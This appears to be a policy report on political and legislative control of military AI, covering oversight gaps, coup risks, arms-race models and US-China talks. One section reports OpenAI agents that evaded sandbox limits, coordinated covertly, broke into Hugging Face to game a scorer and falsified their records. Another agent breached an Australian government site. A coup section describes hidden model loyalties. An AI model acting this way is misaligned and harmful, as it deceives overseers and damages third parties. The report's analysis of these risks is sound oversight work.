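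Congress has more immediate influence through its control of spending. The administration requested $53.6 billion to expand drone production and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. It wanted to pass both through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate and suits large, one-off sums. Senate appropriators instead proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the administration's wider request into the ordinary annual budget, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*. Annual budgets let legislators review results and change the conditions every year, but make it harder for the Pentagon to plan ahead.

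Late in 2026 Trump also directed federal contractors to notify the White House, and work with it, when Congress asks about their government work, according to a summary in Defense Daily's *$3.7 Billion Boost for NSSL Largest Recommended Increase for DAF*. A president has a legitimate interest in protecting secrets and giving Congress consistent answers. But a contractor's engineer is one of the few people who might tell a senator that a system doesn't work, as Bob Peurifoy told John Glenn at Sandia. Engineers may decide not to speak up if their employer must first notify the White House.

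### Who gained control

Hegseth and his appointees gained the most power over military AI in 2026. They can exclude a supplier, waive weapons reviews and direct the drone programmes, and so far the appeals court in Washington has accepted their judgement about Anthropic. The Pentagon's specialists in responsible AI lost influence because their office is mostly empty. A few political appointees, rather than civilians in general, therefore gained control over the military, and they have fewer civilian staff who can tell them whether their orders are working.

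Trump gained power over AI companies more clearly than over the armed forces. NSPM-11 gives agencies a reason to drop a supplier that resists, and the September accord and the new Super Intelligence Force, as announced, deal with how companies manage their own models. His formal authority over the Pentagon is unchanged. If the Pentagon has missed the deadline for the directive, no one has visibly faced consequences, and Trump has not publicly said that he agreed to a delay.

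The courts have protected a company's rights but have barely addressed how the military uses AI. Even a complete victory for Anthropic would settle only whether the Pentagon can blacklist a supplier, not when a machine may choose a target.

Congress lost some of its insight into military AI during 2026 but kept its strongest powers, which a less friendly majority may soon hold. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised close oversight of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). The new Congress convenes on 3 January. If West and Strasiser keep to their timetable, a Democratic-led Senate will question the first head of the Autonomous Warfare Command under oath before deciding whether to confirm the officer.

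## How AI changes the relation between leaders and their agencies

A senator questioning the head of Strategic Air Command in 1960 could assume that the commander knew what his bombs would do, but the first head of the Autonomous Warfare Command may be unable to say how some of the command's weapons will behave. In February 2026 more than sixty specialists met in Washington to discuss how far nuclear experience applies to AI. The Federation of American Scientists' record of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), calls the comparison informative but incomplete.

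A warhead does nothing until someone arms it, and it can only be in one place, so officials could record each year how many the Atomic Energy Commission held and how many the military held. Ankit Panda, a nuclear scholar who wrote a paper for the meeting, adds that only a couple of materials can fuel a bomb, and inspectors know roughly how much of each is dangerous. Nobody can define a dangerous amount of computing power in the same way, because data, training methods and design also matter, so leaders will learn much less from counting an agency's chips than they did from counting its plutonium.

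Custody of AI models is also weaker because they can be copied. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a stock check would show nothing missing, and anyone with suitable computers can run the copy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that an enemy who hacked an automated army could take command of it as well as disable it.

AI also has civilian uses, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes the gap between civilian and military versions as unusually small. This helps leaders learn about faults, because millions of people use similar models and complain in public when they fail, whereas nobody outside the Navy could have noticed that the Polaris warheads were corroding. But public complaints reveal little about a model that an agency has retrained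 on secret data.

Leaders may also never face a single clear decision about AI. After Hiroshima, every government knew that the atomic bomb existed. Panda suspects that AI will spread more like electricity did, through steady improvement and gradual adoption. Agencies might then hand many small tasks to AI before any president has decided how much to delegate.

### The government as a customer

The government owned the laboratories that designed its nuclear warheads and decided what they worked on, but it mostly buys AI from companies that built it for other customers. Several people at the Washington meeting thought that talk of a new Manhattan Project obscures this difference, since the government is not the main builder of AI. It can offer contracts and pass laws, but it can't simply tell a company's researchers what to design next.

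The companies also know more. The Belfer Center's *Code Command and Conflict* (2025) says their advantages at every stage of production have given them "a seat at the high table" in military affairs. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, November 2025), written by three people affiliated with Los Alamos, said the government had little ability to use the best models for many important defence needs. It attributed this to a shortage of computing infrastructure and to slow procurement, which NSPM-11 has since tried to speed up.

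Participants in Washington said that officials often don't understand the models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers don't understand nuclear operations well enough to foresee how a model might behave in a crisis. Bob Peurifoy at Sandia understood both the weapon and the conditions in which crews handled it, but few people have that combination of knowledge about military AI.

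Buying from several companies gives leaders more choice, though perhaps less than it seems. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through direct software connections. A failure at one of them could disrupt many customers at once. Replacing a supplier can also take months, as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed.

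### Decisions that outrun review

Military planning used to roughly keep pace with science. Generous and colleagues give the example of the Navy's new Columbia-class submarine, which began construction in 2020, is due in 2031 and should serve until late in the century. But an AI model can be out of date within months, possibly before its review ends.

Reviewers also assume that a weapon will stay as it was when they tested it. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* makes this point about the legal reviews that many countries carry out on new weapons. Models receive frequent updates and may behave differently from one situation to the next. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of a targeting model that was trained on data from forests and misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Peacetime trials might never reveal the fault.

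In combat, the time for review can shrink to seconds. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, discusses what standard a soldier should meet when an ally's AI recommends a target and he has only seconds to authorise the strike. The soldier still makes the decision, but he has no time to disagree and may not know how the tool works. By Feaver's test, his decision is nominal rather than substantive. One speaker in Washington also defended delay because it gives diplomats time to calm a crisis.

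*Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies at the Pentagon's own university, recommends building legal and policy limits into software and command procedures instead of relying on occasional outside reviews. Permissive action links, the coded locks on nuclear weapons, worked on this principle, but they only had to recognise a code, whereas software that enforces limits on AI may have to recognise a hospital or an unlawful order. Someone also still has to check that the limits work.

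### An agent below the agents

Leaders direct officials, and officials increasingly direct systems whose behaviour their makers cannot fully predict. In the nuclear programme, officials usually knew what they were keeping from their leaders. The planners in Omaha knew how many weapons they had assigned to each city, and George Rathjens could find out by visiting them. But an official in charge of an AI system may honestly give a wrong answer because the system has done something he doesn't know about, and questioning him under oath would not reveal it.

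Punishment also works differently because an AI system has no career or budget to lose. Any penalty falls on officials or a company, who may truthfully say that they didn't order what the system did. Developers can retrain the system to behave differently, a power no president had over the Air Force. But much of this training rewards results, and a system can learn to get the reward in ways its developers never intended.

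This happened at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. The company was testing how well its models could exploit software weaknesses, with fewer safeguards than in its public products. It ran thousands of agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

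| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, but staff on call let the test continue |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff open a security investigation and later rebuild the affected system |
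| 8 July | Agents create a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's servers |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | Another alarm prompts OpenAI to investigate |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack |

OpenAI learned what its agents had done nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim had announced it. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) works out from a conference talk how the company discovered its role. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and was told that Hugging Face had already done so. Yet people at OpenAI had seen the warning signs in May. The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand its importance, so the news had stalled inside the company, much as it used to in the weapons laboratories.

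Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, of the AI-risk research organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the attack. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they report that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack without being told to. Many had impossible tasks, and they were looking for ways to fool the automated scorer. They broke into Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, the attack could not have improved their scores, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around. The company also found that it had accidentally rewarded similar behaviour during training.

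The agents' records both helped and misled the investigators. The agents had written out much of their reasoning, which most human conspirators don't do. But in about 7 per cent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified part of the record of what they did. The falsifications were small, and where agents explained why tampering interested them, they said they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than people. Still, an overseer who relied on those records would also have been deceived.

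OpenAI asked the outside researchers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). This left out the missed warnings in May and June, which a government would most need to understand. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the researchers' report, though they say nothing important to their conclusions is missing except where they note it. The break-in took about three days, but METR thinks a full investigation of such an incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

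This test was unusual because OpenAI had assigned hacking as the task and lowered the safeguards. A military cyber unit might well do the same. But another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website on 18 June while doing ordinary research on public spending on medicines. It read non-public files, though no individual medical records, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI discovered this 54 days later, on 11 August, and took another 30 days to tell the government, in an email to a public mailbox on 10 September. The company said it had spent those 30 days checking the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Better monitoring would have shortened only the time before discovery.

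### When nobody can refuse

An AI system that did exactly what one leader wanted could be more dangerous still. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that anyone seizing power has until now needed many people to cooperate, and that those people could refuse. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Gorbachev collapsed. *Liberty by Design* (Fisher, 2025) adds that officials can also resign or warn the public. A government that had replaced its soldiers and officials with obedient machines would not have to worry about refusals, resignations or public warnings.

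Replacing many officers with copies of one AI model could remove a safeguard against coups, because the copies tend to share the model's faults. Suppose a coup needs 100 officers and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If they are replaced by 100 copies of a model that has the same 5 per cent chance of refusing, and all the copies respond alike, the chance that none refuses is 95 per cent. Real officers influence one another, however, and one refusal may not be enough. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops into Beijing against the protesters, but the authorities sent the army in anyway and imprisoned him.

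Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup. A head of state could openly make military and government AI loyal to himself. Someone inside an AI company could hide a secret loyalty in a model that the armed forces later adopt, and the model might pass that loyalty on to systems it helps build. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan, hack and design weapons faster than anyone could respond.

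The proposed safeguards start with rules that forbid AI systems to help with a coup, even when the person asking runs the company or the country. Independent auditors would check the systems for hidden loyalties, and companies would secure their models against tampering and disclose what the models can do. Several independent groups would have access to the strongest systems. Governments would buy military AI from more than one developer and divide control over it, so that no single official commands most of it.

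Deciding what counts as a coup is difficult. After a disputed election, two people may claim to be the lawful president, and a model would have to obey one of them or neither. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) asks whether systems that control dangerous weapons can allow the kind of disobedience people are capable of. As in the always/never dilemma, a stricter rule against carrying out unlawful orders makes a system more likely to refuse lawful ones. Requiring several officials to approve the most dangerous uses, as Blair proposed for nuclear first use, would at least leave the judgement to people.

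Sceptics can also say that the existing check is weak. American courts presume that military orders are lawful, and soldiers may disobey only clearly unlawful ones, according to Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026). But a plotter has to worry about what soldiers will do, whatever the law allows. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the better objection that concentrated power does not by itself prove lasting disaster. Anyone predicting such a disaster has to explain why courts, rival agencies and the public would all fail to reverse it. In 2026 armed forces still depended on large numbers of people to repair, fuel and guard their machines, so a would-be dictator could not yet do without those people.

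If powerful systems are shared more widely, more people could misuse them. Readers of *AI-enabled coups* also debated how the danger of a coup relates to the danger of AI escaping human control. A successful coup might suggest that the AI was reliably obedient, since it handed power to the person who gave the orders. One reader replied that a plotter would have to trust the AI with enormous power while having few people to supervise it, so a disobedient system could easily keep that power.

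These arguments expose a gap in the usual idea of political control. Feaver wrote about officers who obey civilian leaders, and in a democracy those leaders answer to courts and voters. If AI lets a president ignore the courts and voters, a more obedient military makes the public less safe. In *The AI arms race*, the economist Tyler Cowen makes a related argument that the biggest risk is the government with the most powerful AI becoming "the bad guy itself". He gives the Vietnam War as an example, so the problem isn't limited to dictatorships.

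### AI that reads the files

AI might also make agencies easier to oversee by reducing the work of reading their documents. GAO's survey covered only ten of the Pentagon's AI projects, but a language model could search the documents of all of them. Fisher wants legislators and courts to use AI in this way, with people still in charge, because he expects overseers without AI to fall behind an executive branch that uses it.

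A model could greatly reduce how much staff have to read, even if it makes many mistakes. Suppose an agency produces a million documents a year and 100 of them reveal a serious problem. A model that flags 95 per cent of those, and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, would flag about 10,100 documents. Staff would have only about a hundredth as much to read, but more than 99 per cent of the flagged documents would be false alarms. Staff might start ignoring the alarms, as the guards at Y-12 did.

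The best evidence so far comes from the Hugging Face investigation, in which three people quickly made sense of tens of thousands of messages using software that sorted them into categories. They warn that the software confused some kinds of cheating. OpenAI also used AI to search old training records and found that rule-breaking had been rising before the attack. In both cases people already knew that something had gone wrong and roughly what to look for, so these cases are weaker evidence that AI would have found the problem first. There seems to be no published trial in which a legislature used AI to search an agency's secret files and uncovered an abuse.

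*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) predicts that the effect on institutions will depend on whether AI adds to human oversight or replaces it. The Pentagon's understaffed responsible-AI office could use an AI oversight tool to look at far more projects, but a defence secretary could also cite the tool as a reason not to fill the office's vacant posts.

Who holds the tool matters even more. The executive branch runs the secret networks and grants the clearances, so it will probably have the tool first. A president could use it to find waste and disobedience, or to find someone like Peurifoy before he reached a senator. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems under different kinds of government and finds that the features that help authoritarian rule don't correspond neatly to the type of regime and don't require advanced AI. One of these features is combining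 huge amounts of data in one place, which a system that read every official's messages would have to do.

Congress would need its own computers and cleared staff, and access to original records instead of an agency's selection. It would also be safer using a model from a different company than the agency's, since two copies of the same model may miss the same problems. Agencies would object that a second collection of their secrets gives spies another target, a serious concern after Snowden. Agency staff might also put less in writing. Congress could begin with contracts, budgets and unclassified test reports, where a leak would do little harm and GAO could check a sample of the model's results by hand.

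## Whether tighter control makes a race less dangerous

Leaders who could see everything their agencies were doing might use the knowledge to race faster. People who want tighter political control often argue instead that armed services, laboratories and contractors push a race further than leaders want, so leaders who control them will race less and the rival will relax too.

Tighter control makes a race less dangerous only if the pressure to race comes from the establishment, the leaders want more restraint than it does, and the rival sees that restraint and trusts it to last. Suppose the establishment would spend 80 on a race, its leaders would spend 50, and they compromise on 65. If the leaders gain full control, spending falls to 50. But if the leaders would spend 90, the compromise is 85, and full control raises spending to 90.

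### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how careful teams would be in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

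A safe success is worth 1 to the team that achieves it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the level of enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leading team is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the runner-up has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then its chance of a safe success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The leader can add precautions until overtaking becomes just as attractive as losing:

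s − Δ = s(1 − e), so s = Δ/e

The leader can be completely safe if its lead is at least e. The table also gives the leader's safety level for smaller leads.

| Lead (Δ) | e = 1 | e = 0.8 | e = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 |

With a lead of 0.2, the chance of disaster is 80 per cent when e is 1 and 50 per cent when e is 0.4.

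Armstrong and his colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the equation depends on the runner-up's enmity. If the leader's differs, the runner-up's fear of losing still limits how careful a leader determined to win can be. A president who reins in the Pentagon therefore makes the race safer mainly if Chinese leaders notice and become less afraid of an American victory. They have no reason to become less afraid if he shares the Pentagon's aims.

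Political control could also help by correcting exaggerated threats, such as the missile gap. If e is 0.4 and the true lead is 0.2, the leading team can maintain a safety level of 0.5. If its intelligence agency wrongly reports a lead of 0.1, the team will choose 0.25 and needlessly raise the chance of disaster from 50 to 75 per cent.

Better information doesn't always make a race safer, however. Armstrong and colleagues found that the danger is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose two teams have e = 1 and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 0.6. The chance of disaster is 70 per cent if they know neither capability and averages 80 per cent if they know both, because teams that know they are close cut more precautions. An accurate estimate that a rival is only weeks behind could therefore be as dangerous as a false one.

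The model assumes a single race with one winner, in which nobody can spy, sabotage, attack or change course halfway. It assumes safety work only slows a team down, although an unreliable system can do the same. It also treats each team as a single decision-maker, so it cannot represent an agency that misleads its leaders. Its percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate the real danger, but the model does show why a lead and a rival's fear have to be considered together.

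### Races driven from within

The best support for tighter control comes from the political scientist Charles Glaser. In *The Causes and Consequences of Arms Races* (2000) and *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004), he distinguished races in which a state's situation justifies arming from races in which a state arms more than its safety requires. A threatened state with no better option should arm, and if war follows, the race was a symptom of the state's situation rather than the cause of the war. But if services and contractors push a state to buy more than it needs, the extra weapons frighten the rival without making anyone safer. The rival may also conclude that the state is planning an attack, since it cannot easily tell whether ambition or a powerful arms lobby is behind the buildup.

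Germany's naval race with Britain before 1914 shows how this can happen. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office from 1897, paid for publicity and encouraged a mass Navy League to demand battleships. Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg wanted an agreement with Britain, and in February 1912 the British minister Lord Haldane came to Berlin to explore one. Tirpitz opposed the concessions that might have made a deal possible, and the talks failed.

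But Tirpitz could do this because Kaiser Wilhelm II loved the fleet and took his side. The Kaiser already had plenty of control over the navy and wanted more ships. Tighter political control would have slowed the race only if it had given more power over Tirpitz to the chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, who had too little.

### Truman and the hydrogen bomb

President Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb is harder to reconcile with the claim. In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the Atomic Energy Commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build it. Most of them warned that it might become a weapon of genocide. The commissioners split three to two against going ahead.

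Part of the establishment did push for the bomb. The physicist Edward Teller lobbied for it, and the Joint Chiefs and influential members of Congress argued that a Soviet monopoly would be intolerable. Truman asked his secretaries of state and defence and the commission's chairman, David Lilienthal, to advise him. They met him for about seven minutes on 31 January 1950. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and ordered the work to continue.

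Political control worked well here by most of the tests in this report. Truman heard the objections, made the decision himself and had it carried out, and American engineers exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device in November 1952. Truman had also refused to give the military custody of atomic bombs, so a president can want to control a weapon without wanting less of it.

Other leaders have started races with even less prompting. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small atomic research effort into a crash programme. In March 1983 Ronald Reagan announced a plan to defend the United States against missiles, and several senior Pentagon officials learned of the speech only days beforehand. Agencies later gained money and influence from both programmes, but neither leader had been forced to act by an agency he could not control.

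Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, two of the advisers in 1949, suggested asking other countries to promise not to build the hydrogen bomb. They thought instruments would probably detect a Soviet test, and that the United States could respond to a violation with its atomic bombs. It had 298 of them in 1950 and the Soviet Union had perhaps five, so waiting would have been less risky than it sounded. But the Soviet Union might not have matched American restraint. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, later wrote that Stalin's circle would have treated such restraint as a trick or a sign of stupidity.

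Visible restraint has failed with less suspicious rivals too. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985, and in 1986 he let American scientists set up seismic instruments near the main test site. His military obeyed, and outsiders could verify it. But Reagan's government wanted to keep testing, and the United States carried out more than twenty tests before Gorbachev ended the moratorium in February 1987. The cuts of 1991 went better because by then both presidents wanted to get rid of the same kinds of weapons.

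### Who is pushing the AI race

An AI race could be dangerous even for the country that wins it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes three dangers. At most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. The race could also start a war. Finally, the winner might lose control of an AI far more intelligent than people, which could threaten everyone's survival.

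An AI race could lead to war in several ways. Faster weapons could leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and a country that is falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to machines. Both sides might expect to win, because AI can't be counted the way missiles can. One side might also enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its systems. And if leaders expect a rival's AI to find their submarines or stop their missiles, they may feel they have to act first.

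Rendall and colleagues acknowledge that others are less worried. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligent opponent, and other analysts expect spies to erase any lead quickly. Fearon may well be right about the technology, but a leader in a crisis would act on his fears about what the rival could do, and he might have no way to test them.

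The danger of losing control of AI reduces the need for rivals to trust each other. A government that thinks its own system might escape has a reason to test it thoroughly whatever its rival does, just as the Air Force had a reason to make its bombs safe in an accident. The three authors therefore recommend American safety measures with or without an agreement. They add that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If that is right, American leaders could provoke a race by assuming that one had begun, though secret programmes make China's intentions hard to judge.

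In the United States, much of the pressure to race comes from outside the national security establishment. Companies pay for most of the development, and Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of measures that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", as well as President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Tighter political control of the Pentagon would not change what either man wants.

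Trump sees some danger in AI. At the November summit in Shenzhen he said that "we have to be careful", but he also opposed international rules that might "control or stifle" the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. (SI, for "super intelligence", is Trump's preferred name for AI.) Some other elected leaders want far more restraint. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress also quoted by VOA, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. Stronger control by the president and stronger control by Congress could therefore push the race in different directions.

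### Threatening sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a form of restraint that doesn't depend on leaders wanting it. The paper argues that if one country made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using methods that range from covert cyberattacks that degrade a model's training to physical strikes on data centres. Each country would hold back because it expected this response.

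"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that the leading AI powers are already in a standoff in which rivals would intervene to stop any state's bid for AI dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Rivals have reason to intervene whether the project would succeed or fail, the paper argues, because success may leave them at its owner's mercy, and if the owner loses control, everyone is in danger. The paper combines the threat of intervention with keeping advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states, and with building up chip manufacturing at home.

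Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to make deterrence more stable by explaining in advance how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see more of what happens inside them. Nuclear deterrence had a clear threshold because a country could usually tell whether someone had used a nuclear weapon against it. A bid for AI dominance, however, may look like a company training its next product. Hendrycks and colleagues list defining the threshold as a problem without a neat technical solution.

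Sabotage also requires tight political control. Intelligence agencies would have to prepare attacks on foreign data centres secretly in peacetime, and perhaps keep access to those computers for years. An officer who went too far could start a war, and few people would know enough to stop him. The rival would have to decide whether an intrusion was an authorised warning, a rogue operation or an AI agent acting without orders.

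If a project's owners feared losing it, the threat could slow them down, and that might be enough to make the race less dangerous. The threat could also lead them to hide the work, bury their data centres or hurry to finish before anyone noticed. It is hard to tell which effect would be stronger, because no government is known to have tested the threat against a leading AI project.

### Racing from a secure lead

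Others, including Leopold Aschenbrenner in *Situational Awareness*, think the safest course is to get far enough ahead to slow down with little disadvantage. He argues that a lead of years would leave time to solve safety problems, but a lead of months would not. The race model supports him up to a point. If e is 0.4, doubling a lead of 0.2 lets the leading team move from a safety level of 0.5 to complete safety.

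Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thinks American laboratories' lead is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A lead may also make a president more willing to talk. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says Trump's belief that America is ahead gives him more room to approve discussions with China.

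But trying to gain a lead can make the rival more afraid. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in foreign data centres. Suppose such measures double both the American lead, from 0.2 to 0.4, and China's enmity, from 0.4 to 0.8. The American safety level stays at 0.5, but China is more frightened. Weaker restrictions might shrink the lead without doing much to reassure Beijing, so they would not necessarily be safer.

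A lead may also be too small for the country ahead to feel secure and too large for its rival to accept. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says America is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which he thinks complicates any talks on cooperation.

Finally, someone has to decide to use the lead for safety. Truman had an enormous lead in atomic bombs in 1950 but continued the arms race because the Soviet Union might eventually build a bigger bomb. A president who wanted to use six months of an AI lead for testing would need the companies and agencies to obey, so political control would matter a great deal then, but it wouldn't make the race safer if the president preferred to extend the lead.

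### The American and Chinese dialogue

In September 2026, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and China calls it AI. The next exchange was due by November.

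The topics could include AI agents that escape control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to terrorists, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent said on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported.

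Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the same interview he described a narrower promise, that "no major military operation" would begin without a human being involved. Under the narrower promise, a general could approve an operation once and leave drones to choose thousands of targets. Some of the fully autonomous systems that the American targeting doctrine expects could comply with it.

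No written statement from the summit includes the agreement, according to VOA. China's foreign ministry said that both countries should keep AI under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The same article reports that Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new understanding covers more kinds of weapon, but so far the evidence for it is mainly one American official's account. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

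The incident channel may be more useful, because it requires less of the two governments. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, a prompt call might persuade Beijing that nobody in Washington had ordered an attack. The governments still have to decide what counts as an incident and who will answer the call. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted by VOA, says that each would first need a domestic system requiring AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to share.

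A government can't warn its rival about something it doesn't know. A hotline would not have helped in the weeks before OpenAI discovered that its agent had broken into the Australian government website. CNA reports that the companies in the White House accord have agreed to announce by the end of 2026 how they will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That could eventually give American officials faster warnings to pass on, although the accord is voluntary.

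Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, but by early December neither government seemed to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. Chan told The Straits Times that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Even without a treaty, officials who have already spoken to each other are less likely to misread the first serious incident.

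### What a rival could check

If Trump and Xi agreed to limit a military AI programme, each would want to know whether the other's officers and companies would obey. China could learn a lot about the American side from public sources, such as reports of empty posts in the Pentagon's responsible-AI office, the lawsuits over Anthropic and senators' questioning of the head of the Autonomous Warfare Command. American officials have much less public information about China. They can see whom Xi dismisses, but not what his officers had told him.

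Chinese officials recognise that divisions within Trump's government are driving the latest chip restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has played down his differences with the commerce secretary and says that everyone is following Trump's instructions. If Chinese leaders doubt this, they may court the president and his friendlier advisers rather than rely on a promise from the whole government.

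Laws, organisation charts and promises are weak evidence of whether people obey in secret. A better test would be for a leader to order them to give up something valuable in a way the rival could observe. In 1991, for example, satellites could detect that American bombers had left their alert areas. An AI equivalent might be to shut down a declared data centre for a week at short notice while inspectors watch its electricity meters.

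Suppose American officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that Xi fully controls a programme. They put the chance that a shutdown will go as ordered at 95 per cent if he does, and still at 40 per cent if he doesn't, because the programme's managers know that foreigners are watching. A successful shutdown should raise their confidence in his control to about 70 per cent, and a failed one should lower it to about 8 per cent. The test is therefore much better at exposing weak control than at proving strong control. It also doesn't cover undeclared data centres or copies of the model running elsewhere.

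Inspectors might learn more by following one order through the system. They could ask who is able to stop a training run, watch that person do it and check the records afterwards. But an agency could rehearse the demonstration, and both governments would worry about revealing weaknesses to hackers. The governments could begin with incident reporting, each sending the other unannounced practice alerts and measuring how long it took to find the right official.

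Even perfect proof that officers would obey their leader would reassure a rival only if the rival trusted that leader. Chinese officials who thought an American president was planning an attack would feel safer if his officers might refuse. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would never have a problem while the two of them were in charge, The Straits Times reported. The more a promise depends on one man's control, the less a rival can learn from it about what his successor will do. A treaty or a law is harder for the next president to abandon, but it requires the consent of senators and officials whom tighter presidential control is often meant to bypass.
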